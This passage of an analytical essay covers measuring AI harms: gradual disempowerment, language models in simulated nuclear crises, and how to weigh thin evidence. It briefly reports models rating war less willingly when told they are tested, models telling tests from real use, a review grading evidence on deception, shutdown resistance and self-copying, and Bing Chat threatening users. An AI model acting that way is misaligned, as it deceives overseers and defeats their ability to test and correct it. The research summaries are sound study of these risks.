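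The same checks could help settle whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, an objection that Mitchell and colleagues discuss. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. Both sides are partly guessing, but if people do adapt, the number of planted errors they catch should recover as they gain experience.

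Employers could use such monitoring to punish staff, and supervisors who know about the planted errors might look only for those. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which fits the ratings in the Claude study.

### A society's control

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power. (Douglas and his co-author David Duvenaud also worked on the Claude study.) Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people to work, create and take part. As AI takes over more of this activity, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue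 from a few AI companies has less reason to worry about unemployed citizens than one that relies on their income tax.

Losses in one area could then cause losses in others. Companies with more economic power can shape culture and politics, and the resulting changes can weaken people's economic position. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses could be permanent.

Testing this argument would require an indicator for each step, and every obvious candidate has a weakness.

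| Step | Possible indicator | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The economy needs people less | Workers' share of national income | It falls for other reasons, and the owners who gain are people too |
| AI produces more of the culture | Share of new writing, music and video made by AI | People may still decide what succeeds |
| People make fewer of the decisions | Share of decision-makers who are human | They may approve whatever the AI recommends |
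| The change becomes irreversible | Whether an institution can still work without AI | Few institutions will want to run the test |

The first indicator, labor's share of the economy, is falling, as the argument predicts. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) reported a record low in February, and *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) reported another in June. But Scheid also points to high inflation and rising productivity, and says AI could push the share down further. We can't tell from this figure how much of the fall AI caused, or whether people have lost any control over the economy as a whole.

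How widely people use AI is also a weak measure of lost agency. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, points out that programmers who have AI write all their code are not necessarily disempowered, and may be getting more of what they want. It suggests adding interviews, checks on whether people can predict what a system will do, and tests of whether they approve its decisions without scrutiny. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society that are hard to interpret for the same reason.

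Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the research organisation RAND, recommend measuring control more directly by tracking how many members of "decisive coalitions" are human. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. Suppose a bank used to grant a loan when two officers agreed, and now grants it when one officer and a program agree. The human share of the coalition has fallen from all to half. If the officer almost never overrules the program, humans have lost more control than this count shows, so it needs to be paired with a test such as whether the officer catches planted errors. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to make the decisions.

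Critics doubt that the process would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control and predicts that many competing AI systems would check one another. It also objects that their paper gives no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. This last objection is only partly relevant, because institutions could stop depending on people without collusion. The question about past control is harder to answer, since nobody has measured how much control people had before AI.

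*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues in more detail that if wages disappear, income will still go to the owners of capital, who will be human. A few people would then probably gain power over the rest, unless the AI systems fail to act in their owners' interests. The notes estimate that the chance of all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They add that handing decisions to AI that really serves people could be an improvement. Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "aligned", since an AI system that does what its developer wants may count as aligned yet still leave everyone else with less influence.

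The most important disagreement for measurement is over whether people would notice a gradual loss of agency. According to the notes, a slow process leaves time to study and fix problems as they appear. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline, as if people would never organise or resist. The quick legislation on companion chatbots partly supports this objection, although those laws followed deaths that everyone could see.

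*Memetic Capture* (2026) replies, in effect, that cultural loss is different because it is hard to notice. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI changes the culture, people may come to want the result and feel no loss. That is possible but very hard to test, because people's contentment would be consistent with both loss and no loss. A record of what people valued before the change would at least let researchers establish whether those values had changed and investigate why.

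### When people choose to delegate

At all three levels, researchers need some standard for what the person would endorse, because delegating a decision isn't in itself a loss. In its summary, Anthropic stresses that users in the Claude study mostly asked for what they got, and describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency.

Researchers could ask the woman texting her ex-partner for her opinion straight after the conversation, but the ratings suggest that it would often be favourable whether or not the conversation had reduced her agency. Asking her a month later would be better, because she would know how things turned out. This method would still miss people who came to believe something false and never found out.

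The most practical standard is probably her own wishes, recorded beforehand as in a good study of manipulation. She might say she is happy to have help with spelling but wants to decide for herself whether to get back together. If the chatbot ends up making that decision, she has lost something by her own account. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so researchers would need to talk to her before recording a departure from her earlier wishes as harm.

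One person's endorsement may not be enough when others depend on the skill. A doctor might gladly stop searching for tumours herself, but her patients have an interest in whether the hospital can still provide safe care when the software fails.

A measure also needs a baseline, which the Claude study lacks, so we can't know how many users would have believed the same conspiracy theory anyway, or would have asked a friend to write the message. A hospital about to buy tumour-detection software could establish one by testing all its doctors unaided and asking them which skills they want to keep. It could then give the software to a random half of them first. Repeating the unaided test after six and twelve months would show whether the doctors with software had declined in skill relative to the others, and their earlier answers would show whether they had accepted that risk.

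Such baselines get harder to collect over time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the underlying skills, and these people have no earlier performance without AI to compare with. Researchers would have to compare them with trainees who received AI later, and fewer employers and schools will be willing to delay access.

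## Assessing strategic instability without incidents

Researchers cannot run a trial on relations between nuclear powers the way a hospital can test its doctors before it installs tumour-detection software. They rely instead on evidence such as war games, past false alarms and expert opinion, which measures the danger only indirectly.

### How AI could unsettle rivals

Factors other than AI may also leave officers less time to check a warning. *Out of the Loop Again* lists hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones, all of which would give a state less time to respond to a first strike. In 2019 two analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, concluded that the United States might therefore need an AI-based automated response system. Such a system would reduce what a rival could gain from a surprise attack, but it might leave no officer to question a false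 warning.

AI could also help a state find a rival's hidden weapons. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some would survive a first strike. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) describes an estimate that satellites passing over roads every 24 minutes, combined with surveillance drones, could track mobile launchers in real time. It also reports the argument that networks of uncrewed vessels and aircraft could threaten missile submarines. A state that doubts its missiles would survive has a reason to fire them sooner. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), it would also have to take more ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Fear of being tracked could have these effects even if the tracking doesn't work.

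Officers may also trust AI advice too much, and militaries already use such advice in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data to identify targets. With it, 20 people in an American army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, it reportedly got information to US commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. At that pace, someone may approve a mistaken recommendation they would otherwise have caught.

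Finally, a state that fears a rival will soon gain a decisive lead from AI may deploy its own systems before testing them properly, or threaten the rival while it still can.

### Why none of this appears as an incident

All of these change the probability of a war, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose AI doubles the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 1%. The chance of ten years without one falls only from about 95% to 90%, so a peaceful decade provides almost no evidence about which figure is right. Even 80 peaceful years would be only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

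Smaller events, such as false alarms or bad recommendations that an officer overruled, might reveal a rising risk, but they happen inside secret systems. A military that finds its warning software unreliable has good reason to hide this from its rivals. Every nuclear crisis between great powers has ended without nuclear use, and *AI Arms and Influence* raises the possibility that survivorship bias makes restraint look more reliable than it is.

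### Language models in simulated crises

The best-known substitute for real incidents is a crisis game played by language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) simulated eight fictional nations interacting for 14 days, with the same model running all eight in each game. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models tested escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even when the game began without a conflict.

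The average scores can be misleading. When the game began peacefully, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4, yet GPT-4 never used violence and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took many more actions, including mildly hostile ones, and each one counted toward its score.

Later studies used newer models and different designs. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) replayed the game with one small model and tried to make the model less aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, three models played two-sided nuclear crises against one another and against themselves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times.

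| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 games | 0% to 0.2% of actions for four models with safety training; about 7% for one without |
| Elbaum and Panter | 1 | 10 games per setting | 0.08 per nation per game; none after a prompt about de-escalation |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | 3 | 21 games | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 380,560 answers | Nuclear threat or use in 8% to 23% of answers about escalation, depending on the model; use alone under 2% |

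The last column mixes shares of actions, games and answers, which explains part of the gap between 95% and under 2%. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the use of different models, one side's escalation provoking the other, and rules that required a winner.

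No model made a concession in those 21 games, although eight of the available options were concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which the game would end, and nothing suggests the model had less time to think, so this difference doesn't show that shorter decision times are dangerous. The model was more like a leader about to lose a war than an officer with a few minutes to check a radar screen. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so the study can't fully separate their effects.

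The games give similarly weak support to the idea that states act rashly when they fear a rival's lead. In scenarios about a rising and a declining power, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. However, the scenario included a warning to the rising power that "this opportunity may not come again".

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

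The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, their lowest rate. An earlier test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found models more inclined to escalate when advising the United States than when advising China or Russia. Some differences between countries may be reasonable, since their nuclear doctrines differ. But if the pattern reverses with a new set of models and questions, it doesn't reliably predict the advice a particular government will get.

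### Experts and models in the same game

Without human players for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model is aggressive or whether the scenario would push anyone to escalate. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts in 48 teams a fictional US-China crisis near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games per configuration.

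GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, fairly large differences could have gone undetected.

All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon handle targeting. *AI Arms and Influence* describes this study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people, whereas Lamparth and colleagues write only that the models "can be more aggressive".

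The simulated teams also hardly argued. Their choices did not change significantly even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Games played only by models may therefore lack the disagreements that restrain a real group of advisers or make it more reckless.

These models are now old, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons in realistic simulations remain scarce. The paper compares several models with people in multi-round exercises originally made to train people, a more promising design than a game written for models.

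### From games to real decisions

*AI Arms and Influence* acknowledges that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of the use of nuclear weapons. A critic can therefore object that simulations in which a model plays a president give little evidence of how a real president would act when using one.

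The usual reply is that the games reveal tendencies in the advice leaders may receive. This matters only if officials use similar models, the tendencies persist when the wording changes, and the advice affects what officials decide.

There is some evidence that officials will use such models. Elbaum and Panter report that US national security agencies have begun using versions of commercial models, and that developers are building tools to help senior officials compare courses of action.

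The stability of these tendencies is much more doubtful. Elbaum and Panter cut the average escalation score by 57% with fewer than 50 extra words asking the model to consider de-escalation, and by 48% with a setting that made its output less random. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. A test of one small model doesn't support so broad a conclusion, especially since they didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals.

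Instructions can also backfire. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 then became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

Testing a model can change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 situations. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. The sentence is unusually blunt, but the result suggests that a model could appear less willing to start a war in a government's tests than when officials use it. Tests could also overstate a model's willingness if it recognises that the scenario is artificial and treats nuclear war as part of a game.

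The best evidence on whether soldiers follow bad advice comes from Kahn and colleagues. They had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. When the advice came from AI in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for 702 young adults who had attended university.

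Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues didn't test this. The comparison group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found overtrust mainly among people who knew a little about AI, rather than nothing or a lot. The cadets were identifying pictures of aircraft, with no lives at stake. A more reliable system may produce more overtrust, since earlier research found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate.

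Too little trust in a system can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

The critic is right that nobody can estimate the risk of war from these games, but the tests do support a narrower claim, that general-purpose models can give contradictory advice about nuclear threats. A more direct test would put officers through a crisis exercise, give a randomly chosen half of the teams a model's advice, and compare their decisions. It should also vary the quality of the advice, since a model might prevent some mistakes while causing others.

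### False alarms and expert judgement

Past false alarms have the advantage of involving real states and real weapons. As well as the Soviet alarm of 1983, there was an American one in November 1979, when warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Cases like these show that warning systems can fail in ways their designers didn't foresee, and that people sometimes prevent disaster by checking other evidence.

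The known false alarms don't show whether AI would raise or lower the risk of a mistaken launch. The yearly risk is roughly the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that one leads to a launch. Suppose AI halves the number of alarms, but officers have less time and the chance of a launch after each one triples. The overall risk would rise by half. If the chance of a launch rose by only 50%, the risk would fall by a quarter. Outsiders know neither the number of alarms nor the chance that one leads to a launch, and they know only of cases that governments or participants later revealed.

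Computers can also add to a state's fears without a false alarm. *Out of the Loop Again* describes VRYAN, a program the Soviet Union built to assess the risk of an American first strike. If officials feed such a program mostly alarming reports, its output will be alarming too, whatever the rival intends. A modern system could have the same problem with far more data, and its results might be harder to question because it seems thorough.

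Expert panels can draw on the experience of former officers and officials who can't publish what they know. The survey of AI experts described earlier is of little use here because it asked about races to release unsafe systems, not nuclear crises. A panel of nuclear specialists would be better, but there is no record of AI-related nuclear wars to check its estimates against.

Researchers who ask forecasters to estimate the chance of war could also ask them to predict events that outsiders can observe, such as whether a nuclear power will announce an AI-based warning system within two years. Accurate predictions would be a reason to trust a forecaster somewhat more, though they wouldn't validate the estimate of the chance of war.

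### Who governs military AI

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act covers a commercial chatbot, but not a version that a defence ministry uses only for military planning. It has no rules on nuclear warning systems, but because of the exclusion, their absence is weak evidence of how seriously European governments take the problem.

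States discuss military AI mainly in diplomatic forums, where autonomous weapons are the most prominent subject. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The agreement doesn't commit anyone to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged delegates to move towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

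The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, which can vote without consensus. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a page by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports a large majority for action there, but Assembly resolutions don't bind states.

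Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might do little about the mechanisms described here, because a program that tracks submarines or advises a president doesn't attack anything itself. Overtrust gets more attention. A 2025 draft text from the Geneva process called for measures against it, as does the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI, but it is not legally binding.

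The UN's more general work on AI excludes military uses. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft on governing non-military uses of AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*.

Verification is another obstacle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no realistic agreement could be enforced today, because nobody can verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. This is a serious problem for a treaty about how models behave, but less so for a promise that two people must authorise every launch, although rivals would still struggle to inspect each other's procedures.

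Military AI may be less neglected than it looks, because the count of US federal documents leaves out classified ones. Some rules are public, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, but there may also be strict rules that are secret. A legislative committee with access to classified material could check, and could publish the number of rules and the kinds of systems they cover without revealing how those systems work.

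## Deciding what weak or missing evidence shows

Searching for a harm and finding nothing can be good evidence that the harm is absent, or almost no evidence, depending on how likely the search was to find it if it was real.

### What an empty record is worth

Suppose an analyst starts at even odds, thinking it as likely as not that a certain harm exists. If it does, there is a 10% chance that an incident database contains a record of it. If it doesn't, there is no record, on the assumption that nobody files false ones. The analyst searches and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, the probability that the harm exists is now

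(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

If a real harm has a 10% chance of leaving a record, a search that finds no record lowers the probability that the harm exists only from 50% to 47%. If a real harm has a 90% chance of leaving a record, the same search lowers the probability to 9%.

People who start with different estimates of whether a harm occurred will still disagree after finding no record of it. If the harm had a 10% chance of leaving a record, finding none lowers a 90% estimate to 89% and a 10% estimate to 9%.

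Allowing for false records mainly weakens positive findings. Suppose the odds of harm start out even, and a false record appears 5% of the time when there is no harm. Finding a record then raises the probability of harm to only 67%, rather than 100%, while an empty database leaves it at about 49%.

The 10% in this example is the chance of finding at least one record, not the reporting rate, which is the share of cases that get recorded. If a harm has 1,000 cases and each has an independent 1% chance of entering the database, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An empty database would then be very strong evidence against a harm that common. But the cases are often not independent. If the database accepts only sudden events, it will miss doctors who slowly lose a skill, whether there is one or 1,000.

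Finding nothing in several databases can still be weak evidence that a harm hasn't occurred. If three independent searches each had a 10% chance of detecting a harm that had occurred, finding nothing in all three would lower the probability that it had occurred from 50% to 42%. If all three databases depend on the same news coverage, the second and third searches may add almost nothing.

### Studies too small to find a small effect

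An experiment can also miss a real effect. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose half of the public supports a policy, and researchers want to know whether a chatbot raises support to 51%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 80% power, the number of people they need in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

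where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two levels of support. A shift from 50% to 51% requires about 39,000 people per group. A shift from 50% to 60% requires about 400, because an effect ten times as large needs only about a hundredth as many people.

A study with 400 people per group would detect a 1-point shift only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would find a shift that doesn't exist (5%). If it finds nothing, an analyst who considered a 1-point effect and no effect equally likely should still put the probability of the effect at just under 50%. If a study with 39,000 people per group found nothing, that probability should fall from 50% to about 17%.

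If the small study does find a significant effect, its estimate will be too large. With 400 people per group, a difference has to be about 7 points to count as significant, so a real 1-point effect would appear at least seven times too large.

Researchers need fewer people if they ask everyone's opinion both before and after the experiment. If the first answers account for 80% of the variation in the second answers, about 8,000 people per group would be enough. That is still more than the 3,160 people in the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues.

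A small average effect can matter when many people are affected. In a country with 100 million voters, a shift of 1 percentage point is a net change of 1 million people. A small average can also come from a large harm to a few people. If a companion app makes one user in 100 lose 100 minutes of sleep a night and doesn't affect the rest, the average loss is one minute.

But a small average effect may also make no difference. It may be due to chance, it may fade before anyone votes, or rival campaigns using the same tool may cancel each other out. Multiplying the estimate by the population also multiplies its error. The estimate by Velez and colleagues had a range of −1.6 to 3.7 points, which in a population of 100 million would mean anything from 1.6 million fewer supporters to 3.7 million more.

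### The sceptics' case

The evidence may be thin because the effects are small. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue this about generative AI and elections in democracies. People found few fakes during the 2024 elections, although many experts had expected AI to disrupt them. Meta reported that AI had generated less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during those elections. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election.

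This was reasonable to expect, because persuading voters is hard by any method. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but producers still have to get people to look at it, and anyone who wants misinformation can already find plenty.

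Simon and Altay also doubt that people will adopt the politics of a chatbot they feel close to. Couples mostly agree about politics because they chose partners with similar views, and there is little evidence that they persuade each other. This seems a fair point about political opinions, but it is less relevant to whether a companion app can keep someone using it late into the night.

They admit that the data are poor, but argue that catastrophic effects "would have left clearer traces", such as gaps between polls and results. They also accept that the evidence doesn't rule out subtler influence. A calculation with invented numbers shows why both statements can be right. Suppose that no effect, a subtle effect and a large effect are equally likely at first, and that their chances of leaving a visible trace are 0%, 10% and 90%.

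| | Before the search | After finding no trace |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 33% | 50% |
| Subtle effect | 33% | 45% |
| Large effect | 33% | 5% |

The lack of traces is strong evidence against mass manipulation, but it barely helps distinguish a subtle effect from none. Later experiments don't settle whether a subtle effect exists. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-persuade elite debaters, but most of the persuasive effect faded within months.

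Sceptics also argue that alarm is itself harmful. If people believe that AI is rigging elections, they may stop trusting results or stop voting. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which four out of five respondents worried about AI's role in misinformation during the 2024 US election. Those who followed more news about AI worried more, though this may be partly because worried people seek out such news. Governments that overreact could pass broad rules against false content that restrict legitimate speech, a danger that Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* also raises.

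The harm done by alarm about AI is also diffuse, and there is little evidence of it. Simon and Altay acknowledge that alarm probably contributes little to declining trust compared with other causes. They add that warnings may have helped prevent the harms people feared, and that underreacting to AI may do more harm in the long run than overreacting.

Their third argument is that attention to speculative harms draws attention away from proven ones, such as fake nude images that drive women out of public life, racist harassment, biased systems, purges of voter rolls and the intimidation of election officials. The *International AI Safety Report* may be an example. Its 2025 edition covered bias, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" and left bias to other bodies, such as a scientific panel at the United Nations. But one report's change of scope is weak evidence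 of a general shift, and more US federal documents contain concrete measures against discrimination than against loss of agency.

People also disagree about which harms are proven. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". People can therefore use a demand for stronger evidence to oppose action on harms that sceptics want to prevent.

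In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) focus on who should bear the burden of proof. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that restricting an activity needs a stronger justification when nobody has demonstrated its harms than when it has already done harm. The case for restriction is weaker still if a less restrictive measure, such as making society more resilient, would address the risk. By this reasoning, a government worried about covert persuasion might fund independent tests of chatbots before limiting what chatbots can discuss.

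### The case against waiting for proof

The sceptics' inference works only if a real harm would probably have come to light. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to publish. When Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

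Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help someone who sues the company. Waiting for proof would then favour whoever controls the data, because a company can decline to study whether its app makes users dependent and truthfully say it knows of no evidence of dependence.

Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse traits. A policy based only on easily measured harms would miss those associations. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that researchers lack access to the real conversations needed to study human autonomy.

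Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

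The comparison with tobacco is good evidence that an industry can misuse a demand for proof. It is less useful for judging a harm with little evidence behind it, because the evidence against tobacco was already strong. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

Much of their criticism concerns *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), an article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argues that "highly committal policy" should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence. It sets four goals: a classification of risks, research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, a classification of possible policies, and a plan for matching policies to circumstances.

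Casper and colleagues agree with these goals but find them too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. The MIT list of risks, for example, arguably met the first goal before the article appeared. They also object that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to technology businesses that it didn't disclose. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong.

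The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting and monitoring, though according to Casper and colleagues they don't specify what regulators should do about either. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI. But they argue that it is also a reason to adopt "process" regulation, which governs how developers work and can require them to document and report that work. For example, banning pleading replies in companion apps would be substantive regulation, while requiring companies to assess and report the effects of such replies would be process regulation.

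Process rules are usually cheaper and easier to undo, but they still have drawbacks. Reports on emotional dependence might require a company to analyse very private conversations, and badly designed reports might produce figures that nobody can compare. Process rules still seem well justified where outsiders can't get the data otherwise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers agree on, also asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers.

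Better reporting would ease the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, but governments may have to decide before the reports arrive. An analyst can judge a measure without proof of the harm. For example, a measure that costs $1 billion and would entirely prevent a $5 billion harm is worth adopting if the probability of the harm is above 20%. An analyst who ended at 47% after an uninformative search should therefore support it, while one who ended at 9% after a good search should not.

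This calculation leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which is often sensible if the harm is easy to reverse. Waiting is riskier if the harm is permanent, or if the chance to collect evidence will be lost in the meantime, as when a hospital gives all its doctors tumour-detection software before testing how well they find tumours without it. Measures against a harm can also be hard to reverse, so a temporary rule with a review date may be better than a permanent one.

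A good safety record can be especially misleading when disasters are rare. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the flight that destroyed it. If each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen 39% of the time.

### Grading a thin record

Evidence too weak to prove a harm can still be informative, and researchers can grade it by explicit rules. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this for the risk that developers will lose control of AI systems that act on their own. It grades 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to such a loss of control, including strategic deception, resistance to shutdown and persuasion.

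Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all the important aspects, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They scored each question as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled differences by majority vote. Fixed rules turned the scores into a grade:

- A single "insufficient" makes a study's evidence "speculative".
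- Mostly "caution" makes the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study found evidence against it.
- Mostly "reasonable" makes it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

Someone could apply these rules to De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, in which people said goodbye to a chatbot. It might get "reasonable" for measuring manipulation, because people had said they were leaving. It might get "caution" twice, once for covering only goodbyes and once because the participants were paid and chose their goodbyes from a list. Those ratings would make manipulation "weakly plausible". If a stricter rater called the artificial setting "insufficient", the grade would become "speculative", the same as for a study that found nothing.

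Uuk and colleagues graded six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", including persuasion. They graded AI systems' ability to copy themselves "speculative", because the two available studies disagreed. They graded situational awareness, a system's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". None of the studies scored well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Overall, they graded loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

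The main advantage of this method is that readers who disagree with a score can change it and see how the grade changes. The grade for situational awareness is fragile, since it becomes "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring. It also fits poorly with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, although noticing a test is only one part of situational awareness.

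The review has other weaknesses. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results. The raters could see assessments written by AI models, so their scores weren't fully independent. The systems in the studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, more than a year before the review appeared. The review also leaves out "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them in practice. This is the part closest to loss of human agency, so the review's grades can't be used to judge the evidence on that harm.

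Uuk and colleagues argue that a low evidence grade shouldn't lead regulators to dismiss a risk or to take resources from risks with better evidence. For the most dangerous abilities, a realistic test might be irresponsible, so the evidence may never receive a high grade. Research on the manipulation of vulnerable people has a similar limit.

### "Not found" or "not looked for"

Evidence of a harm may be missing because nobody has looked where the harm would occur. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark* describes how researchers had to build their own archive of AI-generated campaign material. The press was covering deepfakes of national politicians, but the researchers also wanted to study smaller races, where some people expected AI to matter more. They got material directly from the campaigns through an association of political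 consultants. Before anyone collected this material, the lack of reports about smaller races was poor evidence that campaigns weren't using AI there.

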